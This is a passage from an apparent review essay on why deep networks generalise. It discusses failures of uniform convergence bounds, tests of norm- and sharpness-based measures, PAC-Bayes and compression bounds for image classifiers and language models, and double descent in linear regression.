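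The growth on MNIST is a real failure in a reasonable setting, but it isn't universal. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the training settings matter. When Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures on two image collections, most correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set. The exceptions included some measures based on weight norms, mostly in shallow and narrow networks.

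### A good classifier and a data set that it gets wrong

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that in some settings, even for a linear classifier, no choice of function class can fix these bounds.

In their example, each input has a signal part $x_1$ and a noise part $x_2$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The signal part has a few coordinates and equals $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$. The noise part has $D$ coordinates, far more than the number of training examples. Each noise coordinate is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $32/D$, so the squared length of the noise part is very close to 32 in every example, and the noise parts of two different examples are nearly perpendicular.

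The classifier computes $h(x) = w_1\cdot x_1 + w_2\cdot x_2$ and predicts the sign. Its weights start at zero, and training consists of one gradient step, which adds $yx$ for each training example. The result is

$$w_1 = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(2y_iu) = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The signal part always contributes $w_1\cdot x_1 = 4n\|u\|^2y = 4y$, which favours the correct label. The contribution of the noise part depends on where the input comes from:

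- For a new input, $x_2$ has nothing to do with $w_2$. Its contribution is random, with mean zero and a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D = 1{,}024n$, the standard deviation is 1, and the noise outweighs the signal on only about 3 inputs in 100,000.
- For a training input, $w_2$ contains that input's own noise, which contributes about $32y$. The total is about $36y$, so the training error is zero.
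- For a training input with the sign of its noise reversed, the noise contributes about $-32y$. The total is about $-28y$, and the classifier gets the label wrong.

Reversing the noise in every training example thus turns the training set $S$ into a set $S'$ on which the classifier gets every example wrong, even though it is almost perfect on new data. $S'$ was exactly as probable a training set as $S$, because Gaussian noise is as likely to take any value as its negative.

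Uniform convergence therefore fails. It would mean that on all but a fraction $\delta$ of data sets, every classifier in the class has an error on the data set close to its true error. The excluded data sets have to be the same for every classifier. The smallest class that could still give a guarantee contains only the classifiers that gradient descent produces from the remaining data sets. If $\delta$ is at most $1/4$, then in at least half of all draws neither $S$ nor $S'$ is excluded. In nearly all of those draws, the classifier trained on $S$ has a true error below some tiny $\varepsilon$ and an error of 1 on $S'$. These two errors differ by more than $1-\varepsilon$, so no two-sided uniform convergence bound for this class can be smaller than that. Removing every classifier with a true error above $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because the classifiers that fail on $S'$ have true errors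 below $\varepsilon$. The theorem requires $D$ to exceed $n$ by a logarithmic factor.

An ordinary norm bound fails here much as it did on MNIST, because the weight vector is about $6\sqrt{n}$ long, which cancels the $\sqrt{n}$ in the bound's denominator.

The argument depends on the bound being two-sided. On $S'$ the classifier's error is large but its true error is small, which is the opposite of overfitting, so a guarantee against overfitting doesn't need to rule it out. The argument would not apply to a guarantee that only limited how far the true error can exceed the training error. However, Nagarajan and Kolter considered it difficult to make the existing tools purely one-sided. They also showed that PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one-sided form, become nearly vacuous in their examples.

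The result extends to bounds that give each function its own limit, as the Occam bound does. This doesn't contradict the Occam theorem, because the classifier's Occam bound is vacuous. The classifier has stored the noise of every training example, so it has no short description. It generalises anyway because a far simpler classifier, with $w_2$ set to zero, gives the same answer on almost every new input. The four-step argument for a basic theory should therefore allow for trained functions that may generalise because they are close to a simple function, without being simple themselves.

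Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a nonlinear network trained in the usual way. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. It had two layers and 100,000 hidden units. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The researchers then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and swapped its label. The network got all of these points wrong, because its decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to enclose the moved point. Since the points are spread uniformly over the spheres, the altered set is again as probable as the original.

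They conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities near the training points. These irregularities hardly affect predictions on new data, but they prevent uniform convergence from giving a useful bound. The spheres experiment supports this for one artificial task, but the paper does not prove it for image classifiers. It also does not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay or another explicit regulariser.

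### Applying uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the trained predictor may belong to no class with a useful bound. They apply uniform convergence to a surrogate instead, which is a second predictor derived from the trained one and easier to control. For a trained predictor $h$ and a surrogate $g$,

$$\text{true error of } h = \underbrace{(\text{true error of } h - \text{true error of } g)}_{\text{cost of replacing } h} + \underbrace{\text{generalisation gap of } g}_{\text{uniform convergence}} + \text{training error of } g.$$

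To find a surrogate, they remove some of the randomness that $h$ has absorbed from the training set. In the linear example above, averaging the weights over the noise gives $w_2 = 0$. This surrogate makes no errors and belongs to a class with only a few parameters, for which uniform convergence works well. Replacing $h$ leaves only the rare errors caused by the noise to account for, and the calculation for new inputs already limits these.

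Negrea and colleagues worked through two cases. For linear regression with more parameters than examples, their surrogate is the predictor the same method would have learned from noiseless labels. For a classification task on the corners of a high-dimensional cube, modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's example, a surrogate that omits a few bits of each training example is enough.

The reply shows that uniform convergence can be part of a correct explanation even when it can't be the whole of one. Nagarajan and Kolter made a similar suggestion, that a uniform convergence bound might hold for the simple part of a trained network. The reply's weakness is that uniform convergence doesn't bound the difference in error between $h$ and its surrogate $g$. In the linear example, bounding that difference required full knowledge of the noise, which nobody has for photographs. It is also easy to choose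 a $g$ that obviously generalises, but then the whole difficulty is in comparing $g$ with $h$. Negrea and colleagues don't make that comparison for a deep network.

### Testing the measures as predictors

Even a bound that is far too large might correctly rank networks by their generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested about 40 measures in this way on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main set had 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout. They trained each network to nearly the same loss, so that a measure could not rank the networks correctly just by tracking differences in training error.

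Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of networks. It is 1 if the measure ranks every pair correctly, $-1$ if it ranks every pair incorrectly, and about 0 if it is uninformative. A measure can score well above 0 by tracking a single setting. For example, one that identified depth perfectly and otherwise guessed would score 0.362. They therefore also computed $\tau$ among networks that differ in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure gets 0.11 on this controlled score.

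| Measure | Kendall's $\tau$ | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| VC-dimension bound | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap with a little random noise added | 0.714 | 0.487 |

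The spectral-norm bound, which resembles the 2017 bound of Bartlett and colleagues, did worse than guessing for all seven settings. More dropout, for example, usually narrows the gap, but it also went with larger norms, so the norm-based measures wrongly predicted a wider gap. The path norm, which adds up the squared products of weights along every route from input to output, did much better. Measures of sharpness, which is how strongly small changes to the weights raise the training loss, did best.

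Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because it can hide complete failures. They argued that a theory should be judged by its worst prediction within the range it claims to cover. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, discarded pairs where the difference in the gap was within random variation, and recorded how often each measure predicted the direction of the change. After about 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures had at least one pair of settings for which it was wrong every time. The effect of changes in depth was hard for all of them to predict, though a few measures based on PAC-Bayes bounds did well in some cases. Changes in width rarely affected the gap enough to test the measures, so only 328 of 4,000 such pairs were usable.

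They also showed with a simple case why a good correlation may explain little. A support vector machine separates two classes with the flat boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. Its error has a provable bound that depends on the length of its weight vector. Yet multiplying that vector by ten after training changes the bound without changing any predictions. The length reflects how the data and the method interacted, but has no effect of its own on the error.

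Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that when networks are overparameterised, no bound computed from the network and its training set can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every source of data. Two sources of data can agree on all the training examples but disagree on most other inputs. The trained network may then be accurate for one source and poor for the other, but the bound is the same for both. To be valid, it has to allow for the poor case, so it is loose in the good one. A bound can still be tight on natural data and loose elsewhere, but its success then depends on some fact about natural data that the bound doesn't explain.

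A more recent test undermines even the path norm. Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on growing samples of FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With SGD, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell steadily as the sample grew. With Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started above $10^5$ and fell by four orders of magnitude as the sample grew. The test error barely differed between the three versions.

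Zhang and Louis also proved that for networks whose outputs don't depend on the overall scale of their weights, two training schedules can produce the same function at every step while the weights grow enormously under only one of them. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights then differs between the two schedules, even though the network behaves the same under both. They agree that a measure should respond to the training method, because the method affects generalisation, but only where the predictions or the test error also change.

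They had more success with a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that random weights give a function that fits the training data. The bound ranked three image datasets correctly by difficulty and rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels. Louis helped develop this bound, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The calculation also replaces the trained network with an idealised wide one, so it can't reflect the effects of the training method or of learned features.

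Most of these tests concern the second-order question, so a theory that addresses only the first-order question could fail them and still be correct. But norm-based bounds had not answered the first-order question either, because their values were vacuous. Correct rankings were therefore the main reason left to favour them.

### Whether two papers ended the classical programme

Lawrence Chan has argued that the random-label paper of 2016 signalled the end of deep learning theory and that Nagarajan and Kolter's paper brought it about. He uses "deep learning theory" narrowly, to mean the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to networks trained by SGD and to derive bounds that explain how they behave in practice. He thinks nobody has yet produced the kind of result that would replace those bounds.

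Neither paper proved that every bound must fail for a network trained on photographs. The 2016 experiments ruled out explanations based on measures that don't depend on the labels. The 2019 theorem showed that two-sided uniform convergence fails in specially designed cases, and the accompanying measurements showed that leading bounds moved in the wrong direction under some training settings. Theorists also kept working on uniform convergence, as the reply by Negrea and colleagues shows. The large tests of 2019 and 2020 are at least as strong evidence against norm-based bounds as the theorem, because they cover many more measures and use ordinary image data.

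Chan is more convincing on whether a single class-wide bound on the original trained network would account for its success. Nagarajan and Kolter listed five properties that such a bound should have. It should be small, change correctly with width and depth, apply to the network as SGD left it, grow when more of the labels are random, and shrink with more data as fast as the true generalisation gap does. No bound known in 2019 had all five. The small ones applied only to networks that researchers had compressed, randomised or otherwise modified after training. Nagarajan and Kolter suggested that these modifications might work because they suppress the irregularities near the training points and leave the simple part of the function intact.

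## Bounds based on how far a trained network can be compressed

The few small bounds known in 2019 covered only modified networks, but they are the best numerical support for the third step of the argument for a basic theory, that a learner which favours simple functions on suitable tasks provably generalises. The theorem behind that step is the Occam bound. With the weights $P(h)=2^{-\ell(h)}$, where $\ell(h)$ is the length of a function's description in bits, every function satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

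$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

### How short the description has to be

With 50,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a function with an 8,000-bit description (about one kilobyte) has a gap of at most 0.24. At 100,000 bits the limit is 0.83. The limit becomes vacuous when it passes 1, at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, which is roughly the size of six uncompressed CIFAR-10 images. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits to store without compression, which gives a limit of 15. Higher confidence raises the limit very little, since lowering $\delta$ from 5% to one in a billion has the same effect as adding 26 bits to the description.

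Researchers have to fix the code before they see the data. Otherwise they could assign the trained network a one-bit code and claim a tiny generalisation gap. They may still try many compression settings, as long as they count the bits needed to identify the one they chose (ten bits for 1,024 settings).

Wilson gives a procedure for applying the theorem. One trains a network by any method, measures its error on the training data, and stores it as a compressed file. The size of the file, plus a few bits to mark where it ends, is used as $\ell(h)$. The training method need not use $P$, since a code that suits the trained network badly only makes the bound looser. This makes the theorem very general, but also means it contains no information about training.

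### Guarantees for a spread of functions

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single function with a probability distribution $Q$ over functions, which the researcher may choose after seeing the data. The prior $P$ still has to come first. In the version that David McAllester introduced in 1999, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\text{true error}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\text{training error}] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

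The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the average of $\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$ over functions $h$ drawn from $Q$. If $Q$ puts all its weight on a single function, this equals $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$, as in the Occam bound. If $Q$ is instead spread evenly over $2^{2000}$ functions that all do equally well, each with an 8,000-bit description, the divergence corresponds to only 6,000 bits, because there is no need to specify which of the functions to use.

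In a network, weights that tolerate imprecision therefore add little to the divergence. Suppose that, under $P$, a weight has a Gaussian distribution centred on its random starting value. If the weight can still vary as widely around that value after training, it adds nothing to the divergence. If $Q$ has the same centre but only a hundredth of the original spread, the weight adds about 4.1 nats, or six bits. Moving the centre away from the starting value adds more.

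Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this effect to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. They grouped the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images with SGD. They then replaced each trained weight with a Gaussian and adjusted the Gaussians' centres and spreads by gradient descent to minimise the bound. The result is a randomised network that draws new weights each time it classifies an image.

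The network with one hidden layer of 600 units has 471,000 weights. Its test error after SGD was 1.8%. The randomised version had a test error of 3.4%, and the bound on that error was 16.1%. The divergence was 5,144, or about one bit for every 63 weights. The square-root formula above would give a bound of about 24%, but Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper form of the theorem that helps when the training error is small. For a network with two hidden layers and 2.4 million weights, the bound was 22.3%, while the test error was 3.5% for the randomised network and 1.5% for the original. With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous.

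All six bounds for true labels were between 16% and 23%, several times the test error. A researcher who held back some images for testing could guarantee an error of around 3%. But nobody had previously shown from the training data alone that a network of this kind must do better than guessing. Dziugaite and Roy wrote that they could demonstrate non-trivial generalisation but could not account for all of it.

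With true labels, the original SGD weights stayed well within the region where $Q$ is concentrated, even though the centres moved while the bound was being minimised. The randomised network was therefore still related to the trained one, which supports the hypothesis that SGD had reached a large region of weight settings that all work well. With random labels, the centres shifted considerably.

### Compressing image classifiers

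Another approach is to compress the network into a short file and apply something close to the plain Occam bound. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, did this by training a network and then compressing it with standard engineering methods. Their ImageNet network came to 358 kilobytes, which gave an error bound of 96.5%. Random guessing among a thousand classes has an error of 99.9%, so the bound is barely informative, and they called their bounds "far from tight". They also calculated that the bound would be sharp if a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy could fit into 30 kilobytes. The formula above gives a bound of about 36% for such a network, close to its true error of 30%.

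Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the files much smaller by building compression into training. A network with $D$ weights starts from random values $\theta_0$, and training may change them only through a much shorter list $w$ of $d$ numbers:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Aw.$$

The matrix $A$ is random and fixed. A computer can regenerate both $A$ and $\theta_0$ from a short seed, so only $w$ needs to be stored. The method then rounds each entry of $w$ to one of a few levels, which it also learns, and gives the most common levels the shortest codes. For instance, 3,000 numbers that average two bits each, together with the seven levels they are rounded to, take about 6,200 bits, or three quarters of a kilobyte. A larger $d$ allows a better fit but lengthens the file, so Lotfi and colleagues chose the value that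 minimised the bound and counted the bits needed to record that choice.

The table gives their bounds in per cent, at 95% confidence. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers taken from the street, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Dataset | Compressed size (kilobytes) | Bound, prior fixed before any data | Bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
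| MNIST | 0.4 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.8 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| SVHN | 1.3 | 36.1 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | about 46 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The compressed sizes are for the networks used in the third column. These bounds were the best available among those that don't use training data to choose the prior. On CIFAR-10, the previous method gave a bound of about 90%, which is the error rate of guessing. The new bound of 58.2% is still far above the error of ordinary networks, such as the 11% test error of the small Inception network in the random-label experiments on the same images. The bounds also apply only to the compressed networks, not to networks trained without the restriction.

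The bound depends heavily on the method of compression. When Lotfi and colleagues removed weights from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network instead of training within a small subspace, the compressed file was 57.8 kilobytes and the error bound was 100%. A vacuous bound may therefore mean only that nobody has found a good enough way to compress the network.

The bounds in the last column are much lower, and they include the 16.6% for CIFAR-10 that Wilson cites. Lotfi and colleagues obtained it by splitting the training data, training a network on one part, and using that network as the centre of the prior for the other part. This is legitimate because the second part played no role in choosing the prior. But most of the learning took place on the first part, and the bound doesn't measure how simple the result of that learning was. In their experiments the divergence fell almost to zero, meaning that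 the final network was nearly the same as the prior network, so the bound was little more than an ordinary test on held-out data. With 10,000 held-out images, such a test guarantees that any classifier's true error is within 1.2 points of its measured error. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that bounds of this kind don't explain generalisation, and that only the weaker bounds in the third column do. By their reasoning, the relevant figure for CIFAR-10 is 58.2%.

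Transfer learning, in which a network first trains on one dataset and then adapts to another, is an intermediate case. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1%. This bound shows that the adaptation was simple, but it doesn't explain the learning on ImageNet.

### From images to language models

One obstacle to applying the theorem to language models was that their loss is unbounded. This loss is the number of bits needed to encode the next token (a word or piece of a word) under the model's predictions. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) bounded the loss by mixing the model's predictions with uniform guessing. For example, if uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens gets a 10% share, every token has a probability of at least two in a million, so the loss cannot exceed 19 bits. The Occam bound then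 holds with its square-root term multiplied by the range of the loss. A bound is non-vacuous in this setting if it is below the loss of uniform guessing, which is 15.6 bits for 50,000 tokens.

Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters, by parameterising the weights compactly. Larger models had better bounds and compressed further than smaller ones. In the same group's 2022 study of image classifiers, the bounds were better for smaller networks, even though larger ones tend to generalise better. The language model results therefore support Wilson's claim that larger networks are more compressible, but the earlier study does not. The group suspected that nonlinear compression might reverse the result for images.

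The other obstacle was that words depend on one another. The 2023 bounds treated whole documents as the independent examples, which wastes most of the data. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted tokens instead. It used martingale theory, which covers sequences where each step may depend on the earlier ones, as long as its deviation from its expected value given those steps averages zero.

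An illustrative calculation shows how much this helps. Seventy billion weights at two bits each take 140 billion bits. With a billion documents as examples, the square-root term is about 7 times the range of the loss, so the bound is vacuous. With a trillion tokens as examples, the term is about 0.22 times the range. Models can then be compressed far less and still have useful bounds. Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, using methods that included rounding the weights after ordinary training. They describe these as the first non-vacuous bounds for models that people deploy and that write good text. The models covered by the 2023 bounds wrote low-quality text.

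This brings the certified network much closer to the one in use, since people often run language models with rounded weights. But the guarantee is weaker in another respect, because it relies on a martingale argument that compares the loss on each token with the loss expected given the text before it. Taken alone, this argument bounds the average loss on new continuations of the training texts, not on entirely new documents.

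Finzi and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, asked how such bounds change as models grow. Compute-optimal training splits a computing budget between model size and data to minimise loss, which keeps the ratio of parameters to tokens roughly constant. The simple formula then predicts no improvement with scale. At twenty tokens per parameter and four bits per weight, for example, its square-root term is about 0.26 times the range of the loss, regardless of model size.

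Their bound improves because it also depends on two quantities that fall as models grow: the variance of the loss from token to token, and the performance lost by rounding the weights. Lower variance tightens the bound for a given number of tokens, because averages of less variable quantities stay closer to their expected values. Both trends are taken from measurement, and the paper says the reasons for the underlying scaling law are not yet well understood. The analysis gives a reason to expect the gap to shrink with scale, but doesn't derive how good the models will be.

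### Whether a certificate is an explanation

Wilson holds that these theorems formally characterise the behaviour that others find mysterious. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues similarly claimed that compression alone is enough to explain many aspects of generalisation. Critics answer that such a bound puts an upper limit on a trained network's error on new data but doesn't explain why training found a compressible network.

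The critics are right about the theorem, which applies to any function, no matter how a researcher found it. Dziugaite and Roy identified the missing part in 2017, when they listed a question for further work, which was whether SGD necessarily finds solutions with the structure their bound relies on.

This gap is especially wide in the image experiments of 2022. Their networks compressed well because the method confined training to a small subspace from the start, so they are better evidence that natural tasks have simple solutions (the second step of the four-step argument) than that ordinary training finds them (the first). Three of the other studies bear more directly on the first step because they began with ordinarily trained networks. However, Dziugaite and Roy's bounds are loose, those of Zhou and colleagues are looser still, and the guarantee for LLaMA2-70B concerns continuations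 of known texts. Together, these studies show that ordinary training can produce networks simple enough for a non-vacuous guarantee, but they don't show that the networks are nearly as simple as their performance suggests.

A defender can reply that the bounds not only certify individual networks but also respond correctly to changes in the data and the architecture. Lotfi and colleagues trained a convolutional and a fully connected network, each with 500,000 parameters, on three versions of CIFAR-10. On the original images, the convolutional network compressed further and had the better bound. Shuffling the pixels destroyed the local patterns its filters rely on, and the convolutional network became much less compressible, with a worse bound than the fully connected network. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100% for both networks. In another experiment, networks built to respect rotations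 were more compressible on rotated digits than networks that were not. This is an advantage over norm-based measures, many of which failed to predict such changes.

The reply is weaker when the bounds are used to compare training methods. Lotfi and colleagues found nearly equal error bounds for SGD and for gradient descent on the whole training set, 74.7% and 75.3% for a residual network on CIFAR-10, and concluded that the randomness of SGD isn't necessary for understanding why networks generalise. But with bounds this loose, the true errors could still differ considerably. The bounds prove little more than that both methods can find networks that do better than guessing.

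Zhang and Louis separated the 2022 bound into its parts and raised a more specific objection. The compressed network had a large training error, which grew with the number of examples until it was close to the test error. Most of the bound therefore came from training error rather than description length. The published figures are consistent with this. By the simple formula, a 1.2-kilobyte file accounts for at most 26 of the 58.2 points in the CIFAR-10 bound, so the compressed network must have misclassified roughly a third of its training images. Such a network behaves like a small classical model, with a high training error and a modest gap between training and test error. The networks that posed the puzzle had a training error near zero, so a bound on the compressed network does not address the hardest part of the problem.

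They also object that the divergence stayed almost flat as the training set grew, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and so failed to reflect the difficulty of the task. This objection is less convincing, because once $d$ is fixed, the file size is roughly $d$ times the average number of bits per entry and can hardly change, whereas the original method picks $d$ afresh for each problem. Even if the description length is constant, the bound can still tighten as the training set grows, because the formula divides that length by $n$.

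Zhang and Louis also tested a widely used PAC-Bayes measure on a ResNet-50. It gave nearly identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors clearly differed, so working with distributions over weights does not by itself solve the problem. They prefer a bound in which $Q$ is the prior restricted to functions that fit the training data. The divergence is then $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that random weights fit the data. This bound needs no compression scheme or trained network, and its guarantee depends directly on the architecture's inductive bias. But it applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit, which Zhang and Louis acknowledge need not be the network that anyone deploys.

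This work also does not show that a network must be compressible to generalise. Lotfi and colleagues explicitly make no such claim, and Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier is a counterexample. Bounds for unmodified trained networks are therefore a separate research aim, stated in the title of *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025).

The third step of the four-step argument is mathematically sound, and the experiments show that its conditions can hold for real networks. This step explains why a network that fits its training data and has a short description will do well on new data. But for most image classifiers in use, nobody has yet found a description short enough to account for more than a small part of their accuracy.

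### Li and Xu's bounds for the network itself

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, a preprint from May, try to remove the compressed stand-in. Instead of the prior probability of one exact function, their bound uses the prior probability of all functions close to the trained one. Leaving out constants and a small term for confidence, it has the form

$$\text{generalisation gap of } f \;\lesssim\; \min_{\varepsilon}\left\{\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{P(B(f,\varepsilon))}}\right\},$$

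where $B(f,\varepsilon)$ contains every function whose generalisation gap differs from that of $f$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The proof applies PAC-Bayes to the prior restricted to this set. The divergence is then $\ln(1/P(B))$, and moving from the average function in the set back to $f$ costs at most $\varepsilon$.

In principle, this handles Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier. The simple classifier that ignores the noise has nearly the same gap, so it is in the set, and a prior that favours simple functions gives the set a high probability. But nobody can identify the set without already knowing the gaps. Li and Xu therefore replace it with smaller sets, defined by how much functions differ in their losses and, for networks, in their internal features.

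For a fully connected network, the features entering a layer are the outputs of the layer before it. If they vary along only a few directions, changes to the weights along the other directions barely affect the output. Many weight settings then behave alike, and the set around the trained network is large. Informally, the result is

$$\text{generalisation gap} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{L}(d_l+d_{l-1})\,r_l},$$

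where $d_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$ and $r_l$ is the effective number of directions in which the incoming features vary. Li and Xu call the sum, in its exact form, the Riemannian Dimension. It avoids the product of layer norms that inflated earlier bounds, although that product can return inside logarithms.

The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1 that changes at a limited rate with the network's output, weights of limited total size, and limits on how much later layers can magnify a change. Under these conditions it holds for every setting of the weights, and it does not require very wide layers or weights that stay near their starting values. However, it uses the features of the whole population of possible inputs, which nobody can observe. A second theorem uses only the training set, but it also requires, for all weight settings at once, that the features of new inputs vary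 little in directions where the training features vary little, and not much more than the training features do in other directions. This is close to assuming that the features themselves generalise, and Li and Xu pose as an open problem whether simpler properties of the features imply this condition.

They measured the Riemannian Dimension in two families of networks. On MNIST, they widened some layers of a fully connected network from 64 to 4,096 units, which raised the number of weights from 6 million to 115 million. The Riemannian Dimension fell from 64 million to 48 million. In the widest network, the features entering the last seven layers varied along only 12 to 59 effective directions. The generalisation gap stayed near 2 percentage points, with no clear trend. This experiment therefore shows that extra width need not increase the Riemannian Dimension, but it can't show that the Riemannian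 Dimension tracks generalisation.

The results for residual networks on CIFAR-10 are more informative. As depth increased from 20 to 110 layers, the gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points and the Riemannian Dimension from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, apart from a rise at 32 layers. But the theorem covers only fully connected networks. The calculations also used a product of norms in place of the limits on magnification, which Li and Xu note does not by itself establish the condition the theorem requires.

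The values are also much too large for a guarantee. Even without the unknown constants, the informal formula gives a gap of about 28 for the widest MNIST network and 7 for the deepest residual network, and any value above 1 is vacuous. The Riemannian Dimension is larger than the number of weights in all but the widest of Li and Xu's thirteen networks, although they stress that it is hundreds to thousands of times smaller than the VC dimension for the largest networks.

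The preprint also reports that the Riemannian Dimension falls by orders of magnitude during training by SGD with momentum, after a short initial phase. If that pattern is general, then ordinary training tends towards networks that are simple in a measurable sense, which is part of what the compression bounds lack. So far Li and Xu have observed it in two families of networks, and they leave the question of which training methods have this tendency, and why, to future work.

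## Double descent and benign overfitting in simple models

Wilson uses small examples as well as bounds to argue that nothing needs rethinking. He argues that if a polynomial or a linear regression shows the same odd behaviour as a deep network, the behaviour isn't peculiar to deep learning, and a simple model can show where it comes from. He applies this argument to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model gains parameters, and to benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts almost as well as the best possible predictor.

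### The second descent in networks

Textbooks draw test error as a U-shaped curve against model size, with the best size between underfitting and overfitting. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the curve to larger models in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They found that test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit the training data exactly, and falls again as the model keeps growing. Their examples included random forests and linear regression as well as small neural networks. Wilson traces this pattern, now called double descent, back to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

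Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern deep networks, both as they made networks larger and as they trained a network for longer. To cover both cases, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can typically fit with almost no error. They conjectured that raising this number lowers test error when the number is well below or well above the size of the training set, but may raise test error when the two are close. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) restates the conjecture informally. The conjecture unifies the observations, but it doesn't define "close" or explain why the error should peak there.

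Double descent also depends on how researchers train the network. OpenAI's summary of this work, *Deep double descent*, reports that it appears in convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers when training uses neither regularisation nor early stopping (halting before the network has fitted all the data). *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that the effect was most prominent when some labels were deliberately wrong. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Engineers may therefore seldom see the peak, but it remains useful evidence about how interpolation works.

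### A linear model with the same curve

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues derived the curve for linear regression in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). In their simplest case, each of $n$ training examples has $p$ independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The true weights have squared length $r^2$, and $\gamma = p/n$ is the number of parameters per example.

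When $\gamma$ is below 1, least squares has a single solution. Above 1, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, including the noise, and the standard choice is the shortest, or minimum-norm, solution. Gradient descent starting from zero converges to this solution because each step adds a linear combination of training inputs to the weights, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit that is such a combination.

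The excess error is the average squared difference between the prediction on a new input and the noiseless true value. As $n$ and $p$ grow with $\gamma$ fixed, it approaches

$$\text{excess error} = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{for } \gamma<1,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \text{for } \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

The term with $r^2$ is the bias, the error that would remain after averaging the predictions over the noise in the training labels. The terms with $\sigma^2$ are the variance, the error that this noise causes. The table gives the values for $r^2=5$ and $\sigma^2=1$.

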